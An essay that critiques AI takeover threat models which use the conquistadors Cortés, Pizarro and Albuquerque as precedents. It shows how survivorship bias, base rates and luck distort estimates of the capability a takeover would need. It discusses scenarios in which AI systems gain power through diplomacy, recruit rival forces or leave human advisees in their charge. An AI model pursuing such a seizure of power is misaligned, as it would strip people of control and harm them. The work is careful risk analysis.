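# Survivorship bias in using successful conquerors, coup leaders and hackers to judge what a dangerous AI would need

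## Why are successful people used to measure AI threats, and what is left out?

Survivorship bias is the error of judging only by the cases that got through a selection, while the others go unseen. It matters to the study of AI risk because in a popular argument, a writer picks a person or small group that once did something enormous with modest means, often the Spanish conqueror Hernán Cortés, and reasons that an AI with roughly comparable abilities could do comparable harm. A person or group used this way is a threat benchmark. The argument mostly leaves out the people who tried something similar and died, went home or went to prison.

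People want a yardstick for AI threats because how they should prepare depends on how capable a dangerous system has to be. Some researchers fear that a future AI system will pursue goals nobody intended and take power from humans to do it. Others worry more about humans using AI to attack power grids or make new diseases. If either threat would require science-fiction technology, there is probably time to notice trouble in weaker systems first. But if the talents of a gifted sixteenth-century adventurer would be enough, governments and AI companies have to be ready much sooner.

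Writers on AI risk keep returning to human examples because no AI has ever taken over a country, so there are no successful AIs whose capabilities they could study. Humans have been invading empires and overthrowing governments for thousands of years, and breaking into computers for decades.

### The argument from the conquistadors

Daniel Kokotajlo set out the argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), a blog post for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Later writers have adopted his form of the argument.

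He was arguing against a view he had heard from several people in the field, including the researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. In his paraphrase, a single actor needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. It must therefore either start out with a great deal of power, as the United States or China would, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. Fast growth could come from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. But on this view, that process would probably be spread over many places at once, so no single project would get far enough ahead.

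Even some alarming scenarios assume that AIs would need to match everyone else. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes how "merely human-level" AIs could beat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in population and resources. Kokotajlo's conquerors never had such numbers of their own.

Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. He entered the capital, Tenochtitlán, a city of more than 200,000, and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. The expedition was illegal, so the Spanish governor sent a force twice its size to arrest him. Cortés beat that force and absorbed the survivors. Then the people of the capital rose against him, and he fought his way out with heavy losses. For the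 final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies.

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a devastating plague. He got close to the emperor by promising that he came in peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue, took him captive, and gave orders through him for months before murdering him. After that the Spanish ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements before his support dwindled. The Spanish did not gain complete control until 1572.

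Afonso de Albuquerque is the least familiar of the three. Kokotajlo hadn't heard of him until the morning he started writing. Albuquerque usually had around a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and more support from home than the other two. He had a narrower aim, to take and hold the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, and he had achieved it by 1513. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder.

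Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' success only partly to technology. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it expertly, and left, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. He guesses that the other factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which the conquerors got from experience. The Spanish had already taken the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century.

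He draws the lesson that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, despite four handicaps. Each has a counterpart for AI:

1. It may hold only a minuscule fraction of the world's resources and power. Since the conquests ran largely on diplomacy, Kokotajlo suggests picturing humans with AI advisers defeating other humans, with the advisers ending up in charge, rather than an army of robots.
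2. Its technology and cunning may be better than its opponents', but not that much better. An AI might then manage without swarms of nanobots, using better software for drones, hacking, intelligence analysis and propaganda.
3. It may know very little about the world when it starts. Cortés had only rumours of a rich empire to go on, and an AI that learns quickly could also begin in ignorance.
4. It may be disunited. The conquistadors fought and betrayed one another throughout, so rivalry between AIs would not necessarily save anyone.

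Kokotajlo concluded only that takeover by a small AI, in "mildly favorable circumstances", is less implausible than people sometimes think. He warned that he was no historian and that one set of case studies, though suggestive, proves nothing about AI. After readers objected that he had underrated disease, he added that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. He later read three history books on the subject and withdrew that caveat.

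A defender of the view he was attacking would naturally reply that this does some damage to the view, but probably less to its first premise than it seems. The defender can point to the size of the army at Tenochtitlán.

By Kokotajlo's figures, the Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors in the last battle, so by then the two sides were roughly comparable in numbers. Cortés started with 500 men and within about two years led a huge coalition. The weak point in the opposing view is therefore its list of ways to become powerful, which leaves out recruiting other people's armies. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo stressed that the conquerors gained power through a series of episodes, and that rivals became allies, sometimes after a fight and sometimes without one. A defender can still object that conquering Mexico is different from conquering the world,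 and that the three men drew on the reputation of a powerful state behind them. Kokotajlo grants that claiming this backing may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro their audiences.

### The same cases in later writing

Four years later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, used the same three conquerors in his widely read essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that whoever controls superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could quite possibly overthrow the US government. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he supports this with the examples of Cortés and about 500 Spaniards, Pizarro and about 300, and "Alfonso" and about 1,000 Portuguese. He attributes their victories to better technology and an advantage in strategic and diplomatic cunning, and suggests that superintelligence might look similar.

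Compared with Kokotajlo's account, Aschenbrenner's nearly doubles the size of Pizarro's force and omits the native allies, the Inca civil war and the plague. It also describes Afonso's string of ports as the conquest of the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo wanted to show that a slight superiority might be enough, whereas Aschenbrenner has in mind billions of AI systems that think far faster than people.

James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, draws on a wider range of cases. It pairs thirteen risks from superintelligence with historical precedents. Its section on takeover includes Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese, as well as the Norman knights at Hastings, the Bolsheviks in 1917 and Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Miller usually argues that a modest advantage was enough in the human case, and that a superintelligence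 would have a much larger one.

One reader of the article's online version asked for examples of successful defences too, pointing out that societies and living bodies often fight off this sort of threat and that most governments are not under the control of their national guard. Someone replied that they agreed such examples would have made the article stronger. Leaving out successful defences creates survivorship bias because it leaves out the attackers who failed.

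### Counting the failures

Investment funds give a simple example of the bias. Suppose 100 funds of equal size open in the same year. Ten years later, 60 are still running, with an average gain of 80%. The other 40 closed after losing an average of 20%. A performance table that lists only the running funds shows an average gain of 80%. Someone who had put the same amount into all 100, and kept the money from the closed ones in cash, would have gained 40%. The table is correct about the funds it lists, but its average is twice the average for all 100.

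Survivorship bias is worse in one respect for conquerors than for funds, because nobody has said how many attempts at conquest there were. Counting them requires a definition. An attempt is one try at a stated aim by one actor, counted from a stated stage, such as plotting or open action. Cortés made one attempt on the Aztec empire if the count starts at his landing in Yucatán. Starting at the planning stage would add anyone who plotted such an expedition but never sailed. The aim matters just as much. The governor's men who came to arrest Cortés also made an attempt, with twice his numbers, and failed, but they were not trying to conquer Mexico.

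The base rate is the share of all comparable attempts that succeeded, and its denominator is the full set of those attempts, including failures. Three successes in four attempts give a base rate of 75%, and three in sixty give 5%. The accounts of the three successes could be identical in both cases. Kokotajlo thought he had probably got his basic idea from an online comment by JoshuaFox, who reasoned that such a conquest was no fluke because it had happened at least twice, with Cortés and Pizarro. Whether that follows depends on how many others attempted similar conquests.

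To decide which cases are comparable, an analyst must also choose a reference class, the group of past cases they judge similar enough to inform an estimate about a new one. Cortés could be grouped with Spanish expeditions to the American mainland, all invasions by fewer than a thousand men, or all attempts by outsiders to seize a state, and there is no reason to expect these groups to have the same base rate. The choice is harder for AI. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman AI and knew of no earlier attempt to do so, which he attributed largely to such an AI being unprecedented.

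People who use threat benchmarks ultimately want to find a capability threshold, which is the level of capability at which the chance of achieving a stated harmful aim reaches a stated value. The question "How capable must an AI be to take over a country?" includes an aim but no value, so it can't be answered until someone specifies, for example, a 1% or a 50% chance of success. If more capable actors succeed more often, the 1% threshold is lower than the 50% threshold.

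### Possible, likely, or enough

A case like that of Cortés can support three quite different claims, and writers don't always make clear which one they are after.

The easiest claim to support is that the feat is possible, because one success proves it regardless of how many other attempts failed. Kokotajlo's statement that such conquests are "occasionally possible" is therefore well supported. It also suits his purpose, because his opponents had made a general claim about what any conqueror needs. Applying it to AI requires a further argument that the modern world is open to the same sort of conquest, but the problem with that step is not the missing failures.

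To claim that the feat is likely, a writer needs the base rate, which a success story doesn't contain. Kokotajlo's conclusion, "less implausible", is a weak claim about probability. A reader who had put the chance near zero could accept it by raising that estimate slightly. How much the estimate should rise depends on how many similar expeditions failed. Kokotajlo expected to be accused of cherry-picking and denied that there were many such failures.

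The third claim, and the one that matters for thresholds, is that a given capability is enough. Kokotajlo makes this claim when he writes that an AI need only be about as cunning and experienced, relative to its enemies, as the three conquerors were relative to theirs. But whether a capability is enough depends on the chance of success required. Suppose Cortés had been one of twenty captains who attempted the same conquest with the same skill, men and guns, and only he had succeeded. His capability would then correspond to about a 5% chance of success, which meets a 5% threshold but falls far short of a 50% one. If most of the twenty had succeeded, the same capability would meet both.

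A conqueror's success can also depend on circumstances he didn't create. Pizarro, for example, benefited from an Inca civil war he did not cause. An AI with Pizarro's advantages over his opponents might still need a similar opening, or enough extra ability to succeed without one. Afonso is Kokotajlo's best evidence that such an opening isn't always necessary, though he also had more soldiers, more help from home and a smaller goal than Pizarro.

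## What does a list of successes show, and how far can it mislead?

A single success shows only that the chance of success was above zero. If each expedition like Cortés's had a 1% chance, 300 attempts would give a 95% probability of at least one success. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would take about 3,000 attempts to reach that probability. A historian who knew only about the famous success couldn't tell whether the chance was 1% or 0.1%.

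A second success is some evidence that the first was not a fluke, but judging how strong that evidence is requires knowing roughly how many people tried. One online argument holds that such a conquest was no fluke because it had happened twice. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and there were only 20 attempts, two or more would succeed less than 2% of the time, so the argument would be good. With 475 attempts, two or more would succeed 95% of the time, so the argument would be bad.

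### Weak winners and weak losers

People who argue from threat benchmarks tend to confuse the share of winners who were weak with the share of weak actors who won. A capability threshold depends on the second, but we can calculate only the first from a list of successes.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A thousand actors each try once to achieve the same aim. Most are weak, a few are middling and very few are strong.

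| Actors | Attempts | Chance of success | Successes | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 900 | 1% | 9 | 39% |
| Middling | 90 | 10% | 9 | 39% |
| Strong | 10 | 50% | 5 | 22% |
| All | 1,000 | 2.3% | 23 | 100% |

Of the 900 attempts made with very modest means, 891 (99%) failed. The nine that succeeded still make up nearly four in ten of the 23 winners, and fewer than a quarter of the winners were strong. Someone who saw only the winners would have accurate figures, but could easily conclude from them that modest means are often enough.

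Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning one conditional probability into the other, connects the two figures:

P(weak, given success) = P(success, given weak) × P(weak) ÷ P(success) = 0.01 × 0.9 ÷ 0.023 ≈ 0.39

A threat analyst wants to go the other way, so the formula has to be turned round:

P(success, given weak) = P(weak, given success) × P(success) ÷ P(weak) = 0.39 × 0.023 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.01

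Only the 0.39 can be calculated from the winners alone. The base rate (0.023) and the share of weak actors among everyone who tried (0.9) both require a count of the losers.

Weak actors fill so much of the list because they make most of the attempts. An attempt by a strong actor is 50 times as likely to succeed as one by a weak actor, but weak actors make 90 times as many attempts, so the list has 9 weak winners for every 5 strong ones.

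The list of 23 winners would be the same if fewer weak attempts had failed. With 90 weak attempts instead of 900, the weak would have succeeded 10% of the time. With 12, they would have succeeded 75% of the time, more often than the strong.

Political scientists have long argued over Robert Pape's data on all 188 suicide attacks between 1980 and 2001. According to The Monkey Cage's *Reassessing the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), Pape concluded that almost all of the attacks targeted a country seen as a foreign occupier, and that the perceived occupation, rather than religious extremism, was the motive. *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues, 2008) objected that the data contain only cases in which groups used suicide terror. Even if every attack followed an occupation, very few occupations might lead to attacks.

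Pape (2008), in *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism*, rejected the accusation and said his critics wanted him to study "all imaginable instances" in which terrorists might have made a suicide attack. Ashworth and colleagues answered that his data fit "essentially any view" of how much occupation by a democracy raises the risk. Pape was right that it is hard to decide which non-events belong in the denominator. But the count is still necessary, and an analyst who can't make it is left with a very wide range of possible answers.

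### Adding luck

Real actors come in more than three sizes, and the same actor may win one year and lose the next. We can use a slightly more detailed model to measure how far a list of winners misleads.

In this model, each actor has a capability score drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An actor with a score of 0 is average, and one with a score of 2 is in the top 2.3%. Each attempt also has a luck score, drawn independently from the same distribution. Luck covers everything the actor doesn't control, such as a plague or an enemy's blunder. An attempt succeeds if the two scores add up to more than 3.

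The sum of the two scores has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the bar of 3 is 2.12 standard deviations above the mean. About 1.7% of attempts clear it. The winners average 1.75 on capability and the same on luck, because the two scores are interchangeable in the model.

An actor with a capability of 1.75 needs a luck score above 1.25 to succeed, which happens only about 11% of the time. For an even chance, the actor needs a capability of 3. About one actor in 25 reaches 1.75, and about one in 740 reaches 3. A writer who called the average winner's capability "enough" would be about right if that meant a 10% chance of success, but would greatly underestimate the capability needed for a 50% chance.

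The success curve gives the chance of success at each level of capability. In this model, that chance is 0.1% for an average actor, 2.3% at a capability of 1, 16% at 2, 50% at 3 and 84% at 4.

Threat benchmarks are usually set by a weaker force than the average winner, because writers look for the smallest force that ever succeeded. The capability of that weakest winner depends heavily on how many people tried. The table gives the median capability of the weakest winner, so in half of all runs of the model the weakest winner would be weaker than the table shows.

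| Attempts | Standard deviation of luck | Capability of weakest winner | Chance of success at that capability | Capability needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.6% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | −0.19 | 0.07% | 3 |
| 100,000 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.01% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | −0.47 | 0.5% | 4.74 |

The feat is equally hard in the first three rows, which differ only in the number of attempts. With 10,000 attempts, the weakest winner is already a below-average actor. Someone who used that winner as a benchmark would mistake the increase in attempts for the feat getting easier.

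In the last row, luck varies twice as much as capability, and the bar rises to 4.74 so that 1.7% of attempts still succeed. The capability of the weakest winner in 1,000 attempts drops from 0.47 to −0.47, and the average winner's drops from 1.75 to 1.11, even though an even chance of success now takes more capability. When luck matters more, the winners look less capable, but an actor needs more capability to succeed without luck.

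The model assumes that everyone makes the attempt, whereas real actors tend to try when they expect to succeed. This selection into attempting can keep out many of the weakest. The model also separates luck from capability more cleanly than history does. If a captain waits for a civil war before he marches, part of what looks like luck is judgement. Nobody has measured how much luck went into sixteenth-century conquests, so the figures illustrate how large the error can be but don't estimate it for Cortés.

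### Too low or too high

If we use the weakest winner as the standard, the threshold will be too low for judging when success becomes likely. In the first row of the table, the weakest winner is at 0.47, but an even chance of success requires 3.

A list of winners can also lead to the opposite mistake. Readers of a conqueror's biography notice his rare talents and may decide that nobody could succeed without them. The average winner in the model is in the top 4% for capability, but about 15% of winners score below 1, a level that one actor in six exceeds. A government might reasonably worry about any actor with a 1% chance of doing something catastrophic. In the model, that takes a capability of 0.67, and a quarter of all actors have at least that much. If the government watched only for actors as capable as the average winner, it would miss most of the actors it was worried about.

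The table of weak, middling and strong actors has the same problem. Suppose historians write mainly about the five strong winners because they make better subjects. A reader would conclude that the feat takes great strength, although 18 of the 23 winners lacked it.

Comparing winners with one another can also mislead. Across all attempts in the luck model, capability has a correlation of 0.71 with the total score, which measures how well the attempt went. Among winners alone, the correlation falls to 0.31. Capability still affects the score just as much, but weak actors win only when they are very lucky. As a result, capability and luck have a correlation of −0.81 among winners, though they are unrelated across all attempts.

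Researchers who study expertise have argued about this effect. According to *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, many studies found little or no correlation between cognitive ability and skilled performance, and some researchers concluded that ability plays no role in becoming an expert. Critics replied that studying only experts leaves out most of the population and most of the variation in ability. Someone who compared conquerors only with other conquerors could likewise conclude that cunning made little difference, and that a more cunning AI would be no more dangerous. In the luck model, though, going from 1.75 to 3 would raise an actor's chance of success from 11% to 50%.

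Pizarro had fewer men than Afonso and luckier circumstances. This fits the negative correlation and is what we would expect if the winners with the smallest means needed the most luck, but two cases don't prove it.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Social scientists call this kind of case selection "selecting on the dependent variable", which means picking cases because of the outcome the study is trying to explain. The political scientist Barbara Geddes wrote a standard critique of the practice, *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). She took well-regarded studies in her field and retested their arguments on cases she had chosen without regard to the outcome.

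One of these arguments was about why some developing countries had grown so fast. Scholars usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, governments kept tight control over workers during the years of fastest growth. Several scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow, and they had plausible reasons, such as the need to attract foreign investors.

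Geddes scored countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression, using the US State Department's human rights reports, and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among the five usual countries, she found no relationship. All five were fairly repressive and fast-growing, which had impressed people, but they alone couldn't show whether one caused the other. When she widened the sample to developing countries, leaving out a few groups such as communist states and rich oil exporters, repression accounted for 7% of the variation in growth, and more repressive countries tended to grow slightly more slowly. Slow-growing countries repressed their workers about as often as fast-growing ones.

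She cautioned that a simple comparison of two variables can't show that repression has no effect, since other differences between the countries might be hiding one. The comparison does show that the pattern that persuaded people disappears once slow-growing countries are included.

Geddes's intermediate step shows why adding a few failures to a list of conquerors may not correct its bias. When she looked only at East Asia, including its slower economies, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth and seemed to help a good deal. But East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region already partly selected for high growth. An analyst who used Spanish expeditions to the richest parts of the Americas as the reference class for Cortés might make a similar mistake, because Spaniards may have done unusually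 well there.

Even a complete survey can suffer from survivorship bias if the failures have vanished. In the published version of the paper, Geddes imagines a sixteenth-century military innovation and supposes that neighbours conquered and absorbed every state that didn't adopt it. A researcher who randomly sampled eighteenth-century states would find the innovation in all of them and have no evidence that it had ever mattered.

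### Why boldness looks good

Failed companies also disappear from view, and business writers favor success stories at least as much as historians do. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, found that risky practices can appear to improve performance to people who learn only from surviving firms, even when those practices have no relationship to performance among all firms.

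Suppose a hundred merchants put everything they have into a voyage that is equally likely to double their money or ruin them, while another hundred stay at home and keep what they have. On average, the two groups end up equally rich. But ruined merchants leave the trade, so a visitor who surveys those who remain will meet about 50 who sailed and doubled their money, and 100 who stayed at home and gained nothing. To the visitor, sailing will look more profitable than staying at home.

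The same thing could easily happen with conquerors. Cortés and Pizarro both seized an emperor in the midst of his own people. Someone who compares the two is likely to see this as the key to their success, and perhaps it was. But the two stories are also consistent with its being a gamble that would have killed most captains who tried it.

In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) describes how the idea came to Denrell at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought these qualities were "also necessary in order to fail spectacularly", since a founder who can't persuade anyone will never lose much of other people's money. Cortés defied his governor and persuaded hundreds of men to follow him inland, but a captain who led hundreds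 of men to their deaths would have needed much the same qualities.

Denrell also thinks that people describe the same behaviour differently once they know how it turned out, calling a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. This makes it hard to compare the cunning of winners and losers, because chroniclers usually wrote after the result was known.

Warning readers about the bias may not help them much. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports a large randomised experiment in which participants saw examples of successful firms. The founders were all college dropouts for some participants and all graduates for others. Participants then bet on a new firm, with payments designed to reward honest judgement. According to CSSLab (2022), one co-author's research group, people drew false conclusions from the examples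 even though they acknowledged that the examples were biased. The group points out that almost any trait can seem to go with success if a few successful examples have it.

People also seem to be bad at guessing how much failure they haven't heard about. Eskreis-Winkler (2026) found in *The Failure Gap* that people underestimated the number of failures in more than 30 areas of life, partly because failures get less coverage than successes. For example, people guessed that one weapon got past airport security for every five that actually did. This complicates the study of attacks, because when airport security fails, the smuggler succeeds, so people who hear too little about failed defences will undercount successful attacks.

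### The greatest success and the greatest talent

Writers who want a threat benchmark choose the most astonishing feats they can find in history. The people who achieved those feats weren't necessarily the most capable of those who tried.

*A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which firms compete for first place. Each firm's performance follows a bell curve with its own average and spread. As more firms compete, a high average helps less. With enough competitors, the likely winner is the firm whose results vary most, even if its average is poor.

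Denrell and Chengwei Liu took this further in a 2012 paper, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes their two models. In the first, simulated agents with different levels of skill go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next more likely. When this feedback is strong, the agents with the most successes are less skilled on average than those who did merely well. Feedback adds little to the scores of highly skilled agents, who are rare and would have succeeded most of the time anyway. Moderately skilled agents are common, and feedback can raise those who get lucky early to the highest scores. The second model replaces feedback with random noise, and a large amount of luck again makes extreme results a poor guide to skill.

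The reversal requires a different kind of luck from that in the simple model with its bar at 3, where a higher total always points to a more capable actor on average. A feat could be so large that no one can achieve it without a freak event, which guarantees success and happens in one attempt out of a thousand, whoever makes it. The winners would be people of average capability, less talented than the winners of a smaller feat that talent alone can achieve. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, reports a related paradox in a model where performance is just skill plus noise. In that model, the average skill of those who survive selection can rise at first and then fall.

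There is some evidence of this outside the models. *A normative theory of luck* cites an analysis by Liu of 8,297 acts in the American music charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 did worse with their next single, on average, than acts that had peaked between 22 and 30. Keuschnigg and colleagues, whose work Oikofuge discusses, compared the earnings of 49,000 Swedish men with their scores on a cognitive test from military service. Scores tended to rise with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year (roughly €60,000), then levelled off and dipped slightly at the very top. The test didn't measure motivation or social skills, which probably matter for high earners and certainly would for a conqueror.

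Cortés's cognitive ability was never tested, but his campaign looks like a process with strong feedback, since his victories brought him allies who helped him win again. Under such conditions, two equally able captains could have very different results, one ending up with an army of 100,000 and the other dying after his first battle. So we shouldn't assume that Cortés was the ablest captain of his time just because he had the most spectacular result, or expect an AI of the same ability to repeat it reliably.

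### What success stories can do

Geddes called studies of successes ideal for finding out in detail how something comes about. She also valued them for suggesting possible causes and turning up facts that existing theories can't explain. But she argued that they can't test the theories they suggest.

A list of successes can refute the claim that a condition is necessary for success. One success without the condition is enough, even if many other attempts without it failed. Kokotajlo uses Afonso in this way. If Afonso succeeded without a plague, then a plague can't be necessary for a small European force to seize distant territory.

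The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued, mainly from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, that foreign military pressure contributed to virtually all revolutionary crises. Geddes tested this on nine Latin American countries with the social conditions that Skocpol considered important, checking whether a revolution followed within 20 years of a lost war that involved invasion or loss of territory. In seven cases it didn't. Only Bolivia fitted the argument, with a defeat in 1935 and a revolution in 1952.

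Those seven defeats count against the idea that military pressure is enough to set off a revolution in such countries, and no one could have found them by studying only revolutions. But Geddes also found two revolutions without a recent defeat, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979. These bear on whether defeat is necessary, and a scholar who read only about revolutions would have come across both. Geddes didn't treat them as a refutation, because she had set such a high standard for "threat" that each country might have faced a lesser pressure that Skocpol would have counted.

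It is much harder to show from successes that something *is* necessary. Denrell tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth, which is also true of unsuccessful ones. Short lists make this harder still, because everyone on them may share a trait by chance. Even if only 37% of successful conquerors had some trait, three picked at random would all have it about one time in 20. If half had it, all three would have it one time in eight.

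Historians can also learn more from a success by following it step by step, which social scientists call process tracing. They can check when Cortés's native allies joined him, what they wanted and who fought in the final assault. If the allies did most of the fighting, historians can doubt an explanation based on Spanish guns without needing a list of failed expeditions. For AI, the same method can show which steps a takeover might involve, such as getting an audience with a ruler or turning rivals into allies. Researchers can then test whether an AI system can do each of them.

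A historian who cares about only one conquest still faces the problem of selection. In *Insights and Pitfalls*, Collier and Mahoney discuss why case-study researchers should worry about selection bias even when they don't mean to generalise. The claim that Cortés won because of his diplomacy implies that he would probably have lost without it, which is hard to judge without knowing how less diplomatic captains fared.

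A detailed history of a success does at least include some failures. Setbacks such as Cortés's flight from Tenochtitlán and the Spanish losses in Manco Inca's rebellion give some idea of how close the conquests came to collapse. In the luck model, about six in ten winners clear the bar by less than half a point, so we should expect the history of a rare success to include a run of narrow escapes. A historian who finds such a run has reason to think that the same men under the same commander would have failed with slightly less luck.

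## How often did expeditions like those of Cortés and Pizarro fail?

In his original post, Kokotajlo responded to the objection that he had picked three successes from among many failures. He accepted that history has many conquerors, such as Alexander the Great and Genghis Khan, who may just have been very talented or very lucky. But his three came from the same small corner of Europe within about 30 years, and he said that dozens of lesser conquerors from the same place and time had also done very well. He denied that there had been "many failed attempts and a few successes". No other state in the Americas was as large as the Aztec or Inca empire, and the Portuguese had no region comparable to the Indian Ocean where they could have failed.

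He also made a successful prediction. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro when he started writing, guessed that someone else had done something similar at around the same time, and found Afonso de Albuquerque after what he later remembered as 20 minutes of searching. This deserves some credit, because he might have found nobody. But a search for successful conquerors won't turn up the unsuccessful ones. He could have tested his claim better by listing the expeditions of the period first and then looking up how each one ended.

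After the June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a questioner with the username orthonormal asked Kokotajlo whether any would-be conquistadors had failed. He guessed that "a half dozen to a dozen parties" had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar. He added that this had very nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too, and that some attempts to conquer India had probably failed.

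Six to twelve failures is a lot compared with a few famous successes, so the guess fits badly with his earlier denial, though neither the guess nor the denial was based on a count.

### Seventeen Spanish attempts and six Portuguese ones

Cortés's force was an ordinary size for an expedition, though small for an army. According to *Patterns in Spanish Overseas Expansion*, most Spanish expeditions had between 250 and 500 men, with rarely more than 20 on horseback and few carrying firearms. So it is reasonable to compare him with the other captains of his time, who had much the same equipment and often similar numbers.

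The table lists well-known Spanish attempts to conquer or settle new parts of the American mainland between 1519 and 1546, followed by six Portuguese attempts to take ports in Asia. An attempt counts as a success if the attackers gained lasting control of most of what they sought.

| Expedition | Force | Aim | Outcome | Coded as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 | Conquer the Aztec empire | Won, with a huge allied army | Success |
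| Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | About 200 | Found a colony | Local warriors drove the settlers off; he died of his wound | Failure |
| Alvarado, Guatemala, from 1524 | A few hundred Spaniards, far more native allies | Subdue the highland Maya | Spanish rule, after long revolts | Success |
| Ayllón, south-eastern North America, 1526 | About 600 settlers | Found a colony | Abandoned within months; about 150 survived | Failure |
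| Narváez, Florida, 1527–28 | 600 at departure, 300 landed | Build two towns and three forts | Four of the 300 are known to have survived | Failure |
| Montejo and his son, Yucatán, 1527–46 | A few hundred in each of three campaigns | Conquer the Maya of Yucatán | Gave up twice, won the third time | 2 failures, 1 success |
| Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 | Conquer the Inca empire | Won | Success |
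| Alvarado, Quito, 1534–35 | About 500 Spaniards, over 1,000 native conscripts | Take the north of the Inca empire | Disastrous Andes crossing; rival Spaniards had got there first | Failure |
| Mendoza, Río de la Plata, 1535 | 1,300 settlers | Colonise the region | Most died within a year | Failure |
| Almagro, Chile, 1535–37 | About 500 Spaniards, thousands of native auxiliaries | Find and conquer a rich land | Found no treasure and went back to Peru | Failure |
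| Quesada, Colombia, 1536–38 | About 800 | Explore and conquer the interior | Conquered the Muisca; about four in five of his men died | Success |
| Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | About 600 | Conquer and settle | Found no rich empire; half died, including Soto | Failure |
| Coronado, north of Mexico, 1540–42 | 300, plus several hundred native allies | Find and take rich cities | Found none and went home | Failure |
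| Valdivia, Chile, from 1540 | About 150 | Conquer and settle | Founded a lasting colony | Success |
| Gonzalo Pizarro, east of Quito, 1541–42 | About 220 Spaniards, thousands of native porters | Find a land of cinnamon and gold | Found little; most of the party died | Failure |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, 1510–15 | Usually about 1,000 Portuguese | Hold ports that controlled trade | Took all three | 3 successes |
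| Afonso de Albuquerque, Aden, 1513 | 1,000 or more Portuguese | Take the port near the mouth of the Red Sea | The assault failed | Failure |
| Portuguese ships off China, 1521 and 1522 | A few ships each time | Keep a foothold for trade | Chinese fleets drove them off | 2 failures |

*Patterns in Spanish Overseas Expansion* gives the figures for Mendoza and Valdivia. The figures for Narváez come from *A Long Walk in the New World*, a review in The American Scholar of a book about his expedition. Lavender (1992), in *De Soto, Coronado, Cabrillo*, gives Coronado's numbers and the share of Soto's party that survived. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews recent books on both of Alvarado's campaigns. Most of the other force sizes are the round numbers that general histories usually give, and estimates for some, such as Aden, vary considerably.

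By this count, the Spanish succeeded in 6 of 17 attempts, or 35%. The 11 failures in the table are close to Kokotajlo's guess, but his description of them was less accurate. Some parties did wander and starve, but local people defeated others. The Maya of Yucatán wore down two Spanish campaigns, and the settlers on the Río de la Plata died from attacks as well as from disease and hunger.

The list is far from complete, and it is missing both failures and successes. *Patterns in Spanish Overseas Expansion* mentions "fiascos in tropical jungles or endless plains" after the conquest of Peru, and describes early parties on the Caribbean coast of the mainland that ran short of supplies, faced poison arrows and gave up. The missing successes include the capture of Quito by Pizarro's lieutenant Sebastián de Belalcázar, who had thousands of Cañari warriors on his side. Adding ten successes would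 raise the success rate to 59%, and adding ten failures would lower it to 22%.

The failures missing from the record are probably mostly small ones. The recording rate, which is the share of successes, or of failures, that ends up in the record being used, depends on who was left to report what happened. Much of what historians know about Narváez's march comes from two accounts by survivors. If the last four men had died too, the royal charter and the crews of his ships would still have left evidence that 300 people had walked into Florida and vanished. If a dozen men had slipped out of Panama without permission and died, there might be no record of them.

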